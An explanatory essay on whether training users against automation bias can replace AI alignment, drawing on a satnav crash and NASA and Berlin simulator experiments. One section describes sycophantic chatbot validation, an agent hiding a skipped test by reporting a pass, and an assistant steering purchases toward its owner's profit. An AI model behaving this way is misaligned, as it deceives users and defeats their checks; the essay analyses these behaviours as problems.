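# Can training users substitute for aligning the AI model?

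## What automation bias is and what user training would have to achieve

Automation bias is accepting an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself, and so adopting the aid's errors. It can occur in everyday activities such as driving. In November 2023, a driver near Milton Keynes, England, apparently following the spoken directions of her satellite navigation app, mistook the exit slip road of the A5 for her turn and drove down it at speed against the traffic. She and the driver of the car she hit both died. The junction had "No Entry" painted on the road and was flanked by two red "No Entry" signs, according to Google's *Regulation 28* (2024), the company's reply to the coroner.

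National Highways, which runs the road, narrowed the mouth of the slip road and put up very large "No Entry" signs and others reading "Do Not Use Satnav", but drivers kept making the same turn. In *Tracey Haybittle*, the assistant coroner, Cummings (2024), reported that police then found that common navigation apps showed the junction correctly on the screen but gave spoken commands that were likely to send drivers down the wrong road. Google replied that it was unclear whether its app had played a part, and that it planned a new prompt, "after the overpass, turn right". Apple agreed to amend its prompts too, and TomTom said it had recently changed its own, according to the BBC's *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash*.

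The signs were a user-side safeguard, which is any protection that works by changing what the user knows or does. Such safeguards include warnings, training and duties to approve a machine's actions. The new prompt is a model-side correction, a change to the system itself. Google wrote its letter before launching the prompt, so the letter is not evidence that the rewording worked. The larger signs did get a trial, and they were not enough. But a sign is a weak form of instruction, and a driver who had practised with a misleading sat-nav beforehand might have done better. Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether such preparation works and for which errors.

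### The vocabulary of reliance

The slip-road crash was a commission error, in which a user follows an aid's wrong advice even though other available information contradicts it. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an experienced radar operator who overlooks a target that the software failed to highlight, but who would have spotted it unaided. Omission errors are harder to train against, because nothing prompts the user to act at the moment when they should.

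Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Someone who seldom checks a spell-checker's corrections before sending a note to a friend is not complacent in this sense. Alberdi and colleagues cite the psychologist Neville Moray's objection that calling operators complacent blames them when the problem is often the tool.

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Older papers call these misuse and disuse. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. A programmer who is short of time may paste in code she does not trust. A training course can therefore lower people's stated trust in AI without changing how they use it.

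Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is a stricter goal than general caution, because a person who doubts all of the output avoids the system's errors but also loses its help. Much current training aims at AI literacy, which means knowing how AI systems work and fail and being able to judge and use their output. Appropriate reliance is a pattern of behaviour, so evidence that people have this knowledge and skill is not necessarily evidence that they rely on AI appropriately.

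### Why people accept wrong output

The most common explanation is that people are saving mental effort, because checking takes attention and their attention is limited. Alberdi and colleagues report the view of Wickens and Dixon, two researchers on human performance, that operators with a high workload often rely on an aid they know is unreliable, to keep their minds free for other tasks. Ibrahim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and say that people may take the model's answer without verifying it when a task demands more than they can process. If this is right, telling users that the aid makes mistakes will do little, because they already know. Training would have to make checking quicker or make it a habit.

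A different explanation is that people think the machine is better at the task than they are. Users who trust a tool more than themselves are more likely to hand the task over. Chatbots encourage this trust because they write fluently, cite sources and sound certain, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that they state fabrications in the same confident language as facts. Training would then need to correct a false belief. But false belief cannot fully explain automation bias. In laboratory experiments that Alberdi and colleagues review, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers told participants that an automated aid was imperfect and that all the other instruments were completely reliable. Many followed the aid even when the instruments contradicted it.

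People may also feel less responsible when they share a task. Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort in a group, and a computer aid can have the same effect as another group member. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that just having the tool available may be enough, even for someone who does not trust it. The remedy would then be to make people answerable for the result, which depends as much on how an organisation assigns work as on what it teaches.

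These explanations can all be true at once, but they are incomplete. Alberdi and colleagues studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. The software reduced some doctors' errors on some cases and increased other doctors' errors on other cases, and it could increase errors even among doctors who said they mistrusted it. The researchers propose several ways a doctor could miss a cancer without being complacent. The doctor may spend so long explaining away false marks that they search the rest of the image less well. They may also mistake a correct mark for another false alarm when it appears among obviously false ones.

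In the subtlest case, the doctor errs while acting quite reasonably. A screening programme can recall only a limited number of women for further tests. If the software leads a doctor to recall more patients, the doctor has to be stricter about recalling others, and will tend to be stricter with borderline images that the software left unmarked. The doctor may find more cancers overall and yet miss one they would have caught without the software.

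Alberdi and colleagues call their main routes conjectures, and the diagram that links them rests partly on deduction. They conclude that training and procedures, the favoured response to over-reliance, remain worthwhile but do not address all of its causes. Procedures can also backfire. Requiring doctors to record a provisional verdict before seeing the marks guards against a careless search, but it takes time, and time pressure also causes missed cancers.

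### Honest error and failures of alignment

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its users and society would want, including honesty about its own work. The navigation apps in the Milton Keynes case had no aim at odds with the driver's, but their instructions at one junction were badly worded. The mammogram software likewise marks what its calculations pick out, and is sometimes wrong. These errors are honest in the sense that nothing in the system works to mislead the user.

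A system can also mislead because of what its training has made it pursue, and three forms of this come up most often. The first is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The second is concealment, which would occur if an AI agent (a system that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, such as editing files or using websites) reported that a test had passed when it had skipped it. The third is pursuing a different aim from the user's, as a shopping assistant would if it steered buyers towards the products that earned its owner the most.

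Sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, used one of its models to classify about 1.5 million conversations from a single week in December 2025 for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, most commonly through sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed a user's speculative theory. The classifier could not confirm that harm occurred. In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations favourably.

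It is easier to train users to catch honest errors than errors that come from flattery or concealment. A driver can check a navigation app's honest error against a road sign because the sign is independent of the app. A flattering answer repeats the user's own error, so the usual advice to compare the answer with one's own judgement produces agreement and false comfort. Concealment is even worse because it removes the evidence that a careful user would look for.

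Nearly all the older research on training people against automation bias studied aids that occasionally fail by accident, such as alarms, cockpit displays and diagnostic prompts. When these aids failed, users usually had a correct instrument in view. The results apply to a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but it would take further argument to show that they apply to one that tells people what they want to hear.

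### A simple model of the harm

A short formula shows what training and alignment each contribute:

expected harm = error rate of the system × share of errors the user fails to catch × cost per uncaught error

If an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 5 per cent of them wrong, and the user misses 40 per cent of the wrong ones, then 20 of the 50 errors get through. At £100 each, they cost £2,000. Training can lower the share of errors the user misses, while alignment, like any other improvement in accuracy, can lower the error rate. Halving either would cut the cost to £1,000, so in theory the two are interchangeable and the cheaper one is the better choice.

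That equivalence depends on two assumptions. One is that users do not miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. People may stop looking for failures they hardly ever meet, and the simulator experiments on pilots bear on how far they do. Suppose the error rate in the example falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent and the user relaxes, so that the share missed doubles to 80 per cent. Eight errors now get through instead of the four that the formula predicted. The better system is still safer than the old one, which let through 20. Even if the user finds errors so rarely that they stop checking altogether, only 10 get through. Any error rate below 2 per cent would be an improvement even without checking, because there would be fewer than 20 errors in total. The gain could disappear if the user gives the better system more important tasks, because each uncaught error then does more harm.

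The other assumption is that errors are visible to the user. Suppose that 40 of the 50 errors leave some sign that a competent person could notice, and that the user catches 30 of those. Perfect training would reduce the number of uncaught errors from 20 to 10. In general, the share of errors missed cannot fall below the share that leave no sign. Teaching people where else to look can lower that limit a little, but lowering it much further usually requires changing the system so that it shows its sources or indicates how uncertain its answers are.

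The formula also leaves out underreliance. If a course makes users so suspicious that they reject one in ten of the same assistant's 950 right answers, they lose 95 right answers to prevent at most 20 wrong ones. That trade may be reasonable in a cockpit but absurd in a kitchen. In either setting, a study that counts only the errors caught will overstate what the training achieved. Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid may lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

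### Three claims about training

The strongest claim for user training is that it can replace alignment, because developers need not remove errors that users learn to catch. Hardly anyone defends the claim in those words. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, came close in November 2025 when he said that people "have to learn to use these tools for what they're good at". But the BBC's *Don't blindly trust what AI tells you, says Google's Sundar Pichai* reports that he also said Google works hard at accuracy. Gina Neff, a professor of responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London, urged Google to take more responsibility instead of shifting the burden of accuracy to users, according to BOOM's *Sundar Pichai Warns*. A research team that analysed sat-nav incidents favours giving drivers more personal responsibility, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*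 by the SNSF, which funded the team.

The strongest argument for replacing alignment with user training is that training protects people whichever AI system they use, including those whose makers are careless or hostile, and doesn't depend on anyone solving alignment. But to replace alignment, training would have to enable users to catch nearly all serious errors of every kind, including flattery and concealment.

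A more moderate claim is that training complements alignment. Anthropic says explicitly that changes to the model are unlikely to solve the problem fully, and calls user education "an important complement". It argues that users take part in their own misdirection by asking what to do, accepting the answer with little resistance, and sending the message that Claude drafted. On this view, reducing sycophancy is necessary but not sufficient. A developer has an interest in sharing responsibility with its customers, but for this claim to hold, training only has to usefully reduce the share of wrong answers that users miss, without an equal loss from right answers they reject.

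The remaining claim is that people would need training even with a well-aligned model. Such a model would not know everything and would still make mistakes, some of them about facts that only the user knows. Ibrahim and colleagues perhaps come closest to making this claim. They argue that language models, "however capable", may fail the people who use them if nobody measures and reduces overreliance, and they worry that users will lose the skill to judge for themselves. The remedies they consider involve models and interfaces as well as users, so their argument supports a continuing need for competent users more than it supports any particular training course. The size of that need depends on how many errors an honest system still makes and whether people can catch them when they are rare.

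## The NASA flight-simulator experiments on training against automation bias

In the 1990s Linda Skitka and another psychologist, Kathleen Mosier, ran a series of experiments for NASA's Ames Research Center on how often people adopt an automated aid's errors, and whether instruction can prevent this. Aircraft makers were automating more of the work of flying to reduce pilots' mistakes, and Skitka and Mosier suspected that automation would cause a new kind of mistake. They tested students on a desktop simulator and airline pilots in more realistic ones. In the student experiments, they fixed the number of errors the aid made and counted how many the students let through, so the results fit the harm formula directly.

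### The simulated flight

Each student watched a screen divided into quarters. In the top right, a circle drifted and the student used a joystick to keep it centred on a symbol for their own aircraft. This tracking task ran continuously and took most of the student's attention. In the lower right, a pink square crossed a map. Whenever it touched a triangle, called a waypoint, the student pressed one button if the triangle was red and another if it was blue, to simulate radioing a control tower. The lower left held a set of gauges. When a gauge entered its red zone, the student pressed the matching button, and when three did so together, the student pressed a reset button. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who hadn't looked by then missed the event.

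The automated monitoring aid was at the top left of the screen. It displayed a message when an event occurred and recommended an action. The eight flights, each a little over eight minutes long, contained 100 events in total. For six events, the aid displayed nothing although the student needed to act, which made an omission error possible. For another six, it gave a wrong directive, which made a commission error possible. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right, so they could have avoided all twelve errors by watching the lower half of the screen.

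### How students did with and without the aid

Eighty students flew the simulator, half with the aid and half without it. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, compares the two groups on the six events that the aid left out. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Only one of these students followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

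Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Skitka points out that the aided students' scores almost matched the aid's reliability of 88 per cent, which is roughly what they would have scored by doing only what it recommended.

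The students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives even though they underestimated its accuracy. Asked afterwards, they guessed on average that it had announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its directives had been right, when the true figure for both was 94 per cent. A course that corrected these estimates would have had to tell them to trust the aid more. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds, which fits the idea that people make less effort when they share a task. Students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate also made more of both, although the aid did improve accuracy on the whole.

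### Three briefings

Skitka and her co-workers then recruited 144 students to test whether instruction would help. Forty-eight flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. There were four flights this time, during which the aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Each student heard one of three briefings. In the first, the experimenter said that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and in the second, that they must check every directive. In the third, the experimenter explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids, described omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and told the students to check every directive.

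| Briefing | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
| Explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 43% |

The students who were ordered to check and also heard the explanation made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. The order without the explanation had no reliable effect, so the explanation seems to have made the difference.

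The explanation did not reduce omission errors, even though it covered them specifically and told students to keep watching the gauges when the aid displayed no message. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events whichever briefing they had heard, and about half missed at least one.

The researchers tested two other remedies in the same experiment. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. It had no effect on either kind of error, perhaps because it appeared with right and wrong directives alike and so didn't indicate which ones to check. The other remedy was to add a second person. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) presents the experiment mainly as a test of whether crews do better than individuals, and reports that they did not. The co-pilots were told to help watch for events, but they also had 75 multiplication problems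 to work through, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

In terms of the harm formula, the best briefing lowered the share of wrong directives that students followed from 64 to 43 per cent, a cut of about a third. Improving the aid so that it gave four wrong directives instead of six would have had almost the same effect. Students with the standard briefing, still following 64 per cent of them, would have followed an average of 2.56, compared with 2.59 for students who had the best briefing and the original aid. Doing both would have lowered the number to about 1.7. For this kind of error, training and correction were therefore interchangeable over a limited range, and a spoken briefing is much cheaper than redesigning a monitoring system.

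The comparison is less favourable once it includes the unannounced events. Students with the standard briefing let through an average of about 5.7 of the aid's twelve failures, and students who had heard the explanation let through about 4.4. Repairing between two and three of the twelve failures would have achieved the same 22 per cent reduction. The researchers also counted only errors, not how often the students who had heard the explanation refused a correct directive, so some of the benefit may have come from students refusing more directives, including correct ones.

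### Why the explanation helped with only one kind of error

A student who follows a computer's wrong directive while a correct gauge is on the screen may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the computer. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined airliner when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated that the first engine was on fire, while the gauges showed that the first was normal and the second was failing. In each of 18 versions of the story, the students read how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students as a group had no preference for the computer. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable.

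Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because people don't check the other information, not because they check it and discount it. This would explain the mixed result of the briefing. A directive on the screen reminds the student to look at the gauge, and a student who has just heard about automation bias can act on that reminder. When the aid misses an event, there is no reminder. To catch the event, the student must keep glancing at the gauges throughout the flight while steering with the joystick, and knowing about the bias doesn't free up attention for that.

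It also suggests designing the system to put contradicting evidence where the user can't overlook it. The scenarios did this and the bias disappeared, although the students were reading at leisure with no aircraft to steer. In 2001, the researchers Sarter and Schroeder used a more realistic task to test two kinds of display for helping pilots deal with ice forming on the aircraft. One described the problem and the other recommended what to do. Both improved performance when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than they had with no display, and the drop was larger with the display that gave recommendations. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, a 2012 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu cite this result in favour of aids that help pilots assess a situation over aids that prescribe an action.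 Such aids don't require the user to learn anything about automation bias, and they limit the damage from an error but don't eliminate it.

### Professional pilots

Students earning course credit may not care much about a simulated gauge, so Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, studied professional pilots who were used to computerised cockpits. During the simulated flights, the warning system reported an engine fire that no other instrument confirmed. Every pilot shut down the engine, which was working normally. When they later explained their decision, many remembered other signs of fire that had not been there, which the researchers called phantom memory. Phantom memory seriously hinders learning from experience, because a pilot who remembers having checked has no reason to check more carefully next time.

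The shutdown may have been more reasonable than it looks. In two of Skitka's written scenarios, one source called for action and the other for doing nothing. Students asked about a nuclear reactor that might be overheating leaned towards shutting it down, even when the less reliable source reported the problem. The tendency was stronger when leaving the reactor running by mistake could release radioactivity. A pilot might similarly reason that ignoring a real fire is worse than losing a good engine. Airlines or regulators may also require pilots to put some warnings, such as those of an imminent collision, ahead of other information. But a deliberate choice to risk the less serious mistake would not explain why pilots remembered evidence that did not exist.

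In 2001 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tried the briefings on 48 professional pilots flying in two-person crews. No briefing had any effect. The false fire warning appeared again, and this time two crews left the engine running. Those crews also reported, correctly, that no other instrument had indicated a fire.

It isn't clear why an explanation that helped students didn't help pilots. The experiment divided 48 pilots among different briefings, so the groups were small and it could have missed a modest benefit. Or years of warnings that were nearly always right may outweigh a talk about the occasional wrong one. In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues note that professional pilots with more experience were more prone to automation bias. They also cite a 1994 experiment in which experienced pilots were more likely than students to keep relying inappropriately on automated systems after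 the systems had failed. If experience is the reason, the briefing is least effective for experienced pilots, whose errors would do the most harm.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments support this if "prevented" means eliminated, since students who had heard the best briefing still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. But that briefing cut the rate by a third, so instruction is not useless. A reduction of that size is well worth having because a briefing takes little effort, though nobody has shown that pilots would get the same benefit.

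The verdict is also better supported for instructions than for training, because the briefings described errors to people without letting them make the errors, discover them and try again. Mosier and her co-authors make a similar distinction in their survey of ways to counter biased decisions in general, where warnings alone have not been enough but feedback on a person's own decisions has had some success. Researchers in Berlin later tried something closer to such feedback by letting people practise with an aid that failed.

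### Why people check a reliable aid less

The harm formula assumes that people don't miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gives reason to doubt this. Participants did several flight tasks at once, one of which was automated, and had to notice when the automation failed. They detected 33 per cent of the failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied over time.

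The usual explanation is that the other tasks compete for attention, and each time people check the automated task and find nothing wrong, checking again seems less necessary. When an aid goes through periods of low reliability, people keep finding errors, which gives them a reason to keep checking. Related experiments found less complacency when participants had only the automated task to watch. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

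In the formula, these figures give a miss rate of 67 per cent under constant reliability and 18 per cent under variable reliability. If a better aid led its users to check less and their miss rate rose by that much, it would have to make only about a quarter as many errors as the old one to do no more harm. This is a pessimistic reading, because the experiment compared constant with variable reliability, not a worse aid with a better one. It therefore does not show that every gain in accuracy sharply reduces checking. It does show that the aid's behaviour can change the share of errors people miss several-fold, even when the people and their instructions stay the same.

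The psychologist Neville Moray, who disliked the word "complacency", objected to the conclusions researchers drew from such results. He argued that people should check a system about as often as its reliability warrants, so rarely checking a very reliable one can be good judgement. Somebody who checks at the ideal rate will still miss failures that fall between checks, so a low detection rate doesn't prove carelessness.

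The objection is partly right about the student experiments. A check is worth making when the chance of a failure, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from making the check. A student who followed a wrong directive lost nothing important, while every look at the gauges took attention from the joystick. Students who mostly followed the aid scored better than those who had no aid.

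The argument for matching checks to a system's reliability alone is weaker in a cockpit. Aircraft systems are so reliable that a pilot who followed it would hardly ever check them. But a missed failure can kill hundreds of people, and a loss that large can justify frequent checks even when the chance of failure is minute.

Another way to answer Moray is to work out the ideal monitoring rate and compare people with it. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* does this for a flight simulation by assigning penalties to the ways a person can divide their attention. The best strategy in the model was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to data from earlier experiments, participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that incurred higher penalties. That counts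 against the claim that these participants were just adjusting sensibly to a good system, although the result depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

### Making users answer for their decisions

If people check too little because checking brings them no benefit, the obvious remedy is to hold them accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their decisions to somebody. Skitka, Mosier and their colleague Mark Burdick tested this on students in the same kind of simulated flight. They made some students feel accountable for their accuracy, speed or overall performance, and did not hold the others accountable. Students accountable for accuracy or overall performance checked the aid more often and made fewer commission errors. They also made fewer omission errors, which none of the briefings had reduced, and took no longer to respond.

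The same idea failed with professional pilots when experimenters tried to impose it. In the 1998 study, the researchers told one group of pilots that they would monitor and evaluate how the pilots used the automation, then ask them to justify it in an interview. For the other group, they switched off the monitors, pointed the video camera away and said that the data-collection computer had broken down. Mosier and colleagues reported that this difference in treatment had no significant effect on performance.

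However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments and less likely to make errors. In their 2012 report, Mosier and colleagues infer that accountability works on professionals only if they internalise it. They recommend that airlines build a culture that supports accountability and teach pilots which indicators to check.

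This is weaker evidence than the student experiment because the researchers found the pattern only after the fact, and conscientious pilots may both feel responsible and check their instruments without the feeling causing the checks. There is little other research to settle this. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, finds it surprising how few studies have looked at accountability between people and automation rather than between people.

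Students and pilots may have responded differently to accountability because they already had different amounts at stake. Students in a laboratory have no reason to worry about a missed gauge until an experimenter holds them accountable, whereas airline pilots are inspected throughout their careers, so one more observer probably adds little. If so, accountability would help casual users most, since they often have nobody to answer to. An employer can require staff to justify how they used an aid, but a person who uses one at home usually has only their own sense of responsibility, and the NASA experiments did not find a way to instil that.

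## The Berlin experiments on practising with a failing aid

Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology made an aid fail during training, so that people would discover its errors themselves rather than hear about them in a briefing. Earlier research had found that even one failure can sharply lower a person's trust in a machine, and the Berlin group expected that people who trusted the aid less would check it more. Two small experiments published in 2008 supported this, but only for the kind of failure people had practised with.

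### The life-support task

Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system automatically kept the cabin's oxygen, pressure, temperature and other readings within set limits until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, displayed a diagnosis and listed the steps for dealing with the fault. The participant acknowledged the alarm, controlled the damaged part by hand and sent a repair order, which took effect a minute later if the diagnosis was right. Throughout, participants also had to record one reading every 60 seconds and click an icon whenever it appeared.

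The aid could fail by raising no alarm, which could lead to an omission error, or by giving a false diagnosis, which could lead to a commission error. Participants could always check the tank levels, gas flows and graphs that would expose either failure, but each was hidden until they clicked on it and disappeared again after ten seconds. The clicks therefore showed what each person had looked at and when.

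The researchers used that record to measure two kinds of checking. To see how closely people watched for faults the aid had missed, they counted clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid displayed nothing. To see how well people checked diagnoses, they identified the readings needed to verify each one and calculated what share of them the person opened before sending the repair order. Someone who opened two of four such readings scored 0.5, however many irrelevant ones they also opened.

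### Practice with missed alarms

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, report an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following the prescribed procedure. The students spent a day learning to find faults by hand. The next day they learned to use the aid, and the experimenters warned all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

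For half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten faults in training. These students kept a list of the faults they noticed, and an experimenter went through it with them every 20 minutes so that they would learn of any miss. For the other half, the aid detected and diagnosed all ten faults correctly. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

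| Failure of the aid in the test | Error rate after a warning and practice with missed alarms | Error rate after a warning only |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |
| False diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice made a large difference at the first missed alarm. The groups were so small that 18.2 per cent is two people, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The students who had practised also opened about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, against 14 for the others. Practice thus reduced omission errors, which none of the NASA briefings had done.

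By the second missed alarm, the gap had nearly vanished because the other students had improved. They seem to have learned from the first real miss what their colleagues had learned in training. The training therefore helped mainly with the first failure. That matters where a single missed alarm can kill someone, but in a job where early mistakes do little harm and people find out about them, ordinary experience may teach the same lesson.

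The practice did not help students catch false diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 per cent of the relevant readings, and about three-quarters of the students followed the wrong advice, in almost equal numbers from each group. Those who caught the false diagnosis had checked earlier diagnoses more thoroughly, opening 89 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. But they had not watched more closely for missed faults, so checking diagnoses and watching for missed faults appear to be separate habits.

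Adding up the table's rows shows that the average student let through about 1.8 of the aid's three failures with only a warning and about 1.1 with practice as well, a cut of more than a third. If engineers had instead corrected the one false diagnosis, students who had only been warned would have let through about 1.0, so the repair would have helped slightly more than the training.

### Practice with false diagnoses

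The companion experiment, also with 24 participants, reversed the arrangement. During training, the aid raised every alarm but gave some people false diagnoses. In the test, those people checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it might fail. But according to Bahner and colleagues, the people given false diagnoses did not open more readings than the others while the aid was silent.

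The researchers noticed this lack of carry-over only when they explored the data afterwards, so by itself it would be weak evidence. But they then predicted the equivalent result for missed alarms before running that experiment, and the prediction held. Together, the two results are good evidence that what people learn from a failing aid is specific to the failure.

That specificity is not obviously a fault in the learners. The students who practised with missed alarms had seen ten training faults, and whenever the aid offered a diagnosis, it was correct. They had reason to distrust its silence and trust its diagnoses, and they did both. Bahner and colleagues regard this ability to tell a system's functions apart as a precondition for an appropriate level of trust. Distrust of the whole aid might have caught more false diagnoses, but it would also have made people recheck functions that worked.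 When people learn appropriate reliance from experience, they learn it only for the kinds of behaviour they have seen from the aid.

### Looking without seeing

In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to prove it wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch investigated such errors in two larger experiments, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012). They used a stricter standard for a complete check, counting only the readings necessary to settle a diagnosis beyond doubt. Simple faults required two readings, and the hardest ones also required the student to intervene in the system and watch what happened.

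In one of these experiments, 42 students worked with an aid and 14 without. The aided students opened more than 90 per cent of the necessary readings on average. When the aid finally gave a false diagnosis, 18 of them followed it, including 11 who had carried out the complete check. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for students with the same basic training to interpret.

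The students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual, which suggests that they never registered the contradiction, rather than weighing it and siding with the aid.

To test that explanation, the researchers ran another experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of those could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly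 explain why. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling what they had checked.

Three students remembered a normal reading that was not there, like the pilots in the NASA simulator who remembered signs of an engine fire. The questionnaire cannot show whether the students misread the flow or read it correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. The unchanged viewing times in the other experiment favour misreading, though five people are very few to base a theory on.

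If the theory is right, it complicates Skitka's conclusion that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check. It also explains why telling these people to check doesn't prevent their errors. They followed the instruction and opened the right readings in the right order, so a supervisor going through the log would have found nothing to criticise. But they didn't compare the readings with the diagnosis. People can skip that step without noticing, especially after a long run of correct diagnoses, when the comparison has come out the same way every time.

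Having people record their own diagnosis first, as the doctors do before seeing the mammogram software's marks, might force the comparison. The unaided students' success suggests this would work for many faults and take just as long. Changing how much the aid did made no clear difference. Manzey and colleagues compared an aid that only diagnosed faults with one that also recommended actions and one that carried them out on approval. Between 36 and 50 per cent of students followed the false diagnosis with each version, and with only 14 students per version, the differences could easily be due to chance.

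### How long the lesson lasts

The experiment with 88 students also tested whether the effect of a failure wears off. Half of the students received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a false one that ended the session. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had described the same students two years earlier in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

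The final false diagnosis was followed by 20 per cent of the students who had not experienced an earlier failure, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. Over two hours and 20 correct diagnoses, students who had experienced an early failure kept opening 97 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for the others, without taking significantly longer. Their stated trust in the aid slowly recovered, so anyone relying on a survey of that trust would have concluded that the effect of the early failure was fading, although their behaviour showed no sign of this.

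The evidence on errors is less reassuring once the short and long sessions are separated:

| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from the short session. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but groups of 22 are too small to rule one out. The experiment supports the claim that people keep checking for two hours after a single failure. It is uncertain whether they also keep catching errors, particularly as some people check without noticing the error.

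The longest interval between training and testing in this line of research is a week. In a 2016 experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulation, with an aid that was fully reliable, prone to missed faults or prone to false diagnoses. They returned a week later and faced both kinds of failure. Those who had practised with missed faults but not false diagnoses were very prone to follow a false diagnosis. The differences in trust that the training had produced disappeared during the three-hour test. Industrial operators may go months or years between failures, and these experiments did not test how often they would need a refresher.

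Despite the verdict of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training prevented a good deal of automation bias in Manzey's own experiments, within narrow limits. The share of people who followed a false diagnosis was 21 per cent in one of the 2008 experiments and 74 per cent in the other, though the tasks were nearly the same. None of these percentages should therefore be applied to a real control room.

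### Failures that trainers can stage

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function an aid has. This is quite feasible for the spacecraft aid, which has an alarm and a diagnosis, because a trainer can make each fail in an afternoon. More versatile systems have many more failures to cover. A chatbot that translates, calculates, summarises and gives advice can fail differently at each task, and an update may change how it fails.

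Such training may add little if an engineer could remove the staged failure instead. But a trainer can stage a failure knowing only that the alarm sometimes stays silent, while an engineer has to find out why. Practice can therefore protect people from a type of failure whose causes nobody has yet traced, or that would cost too much to eliminate. It can't do much about a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

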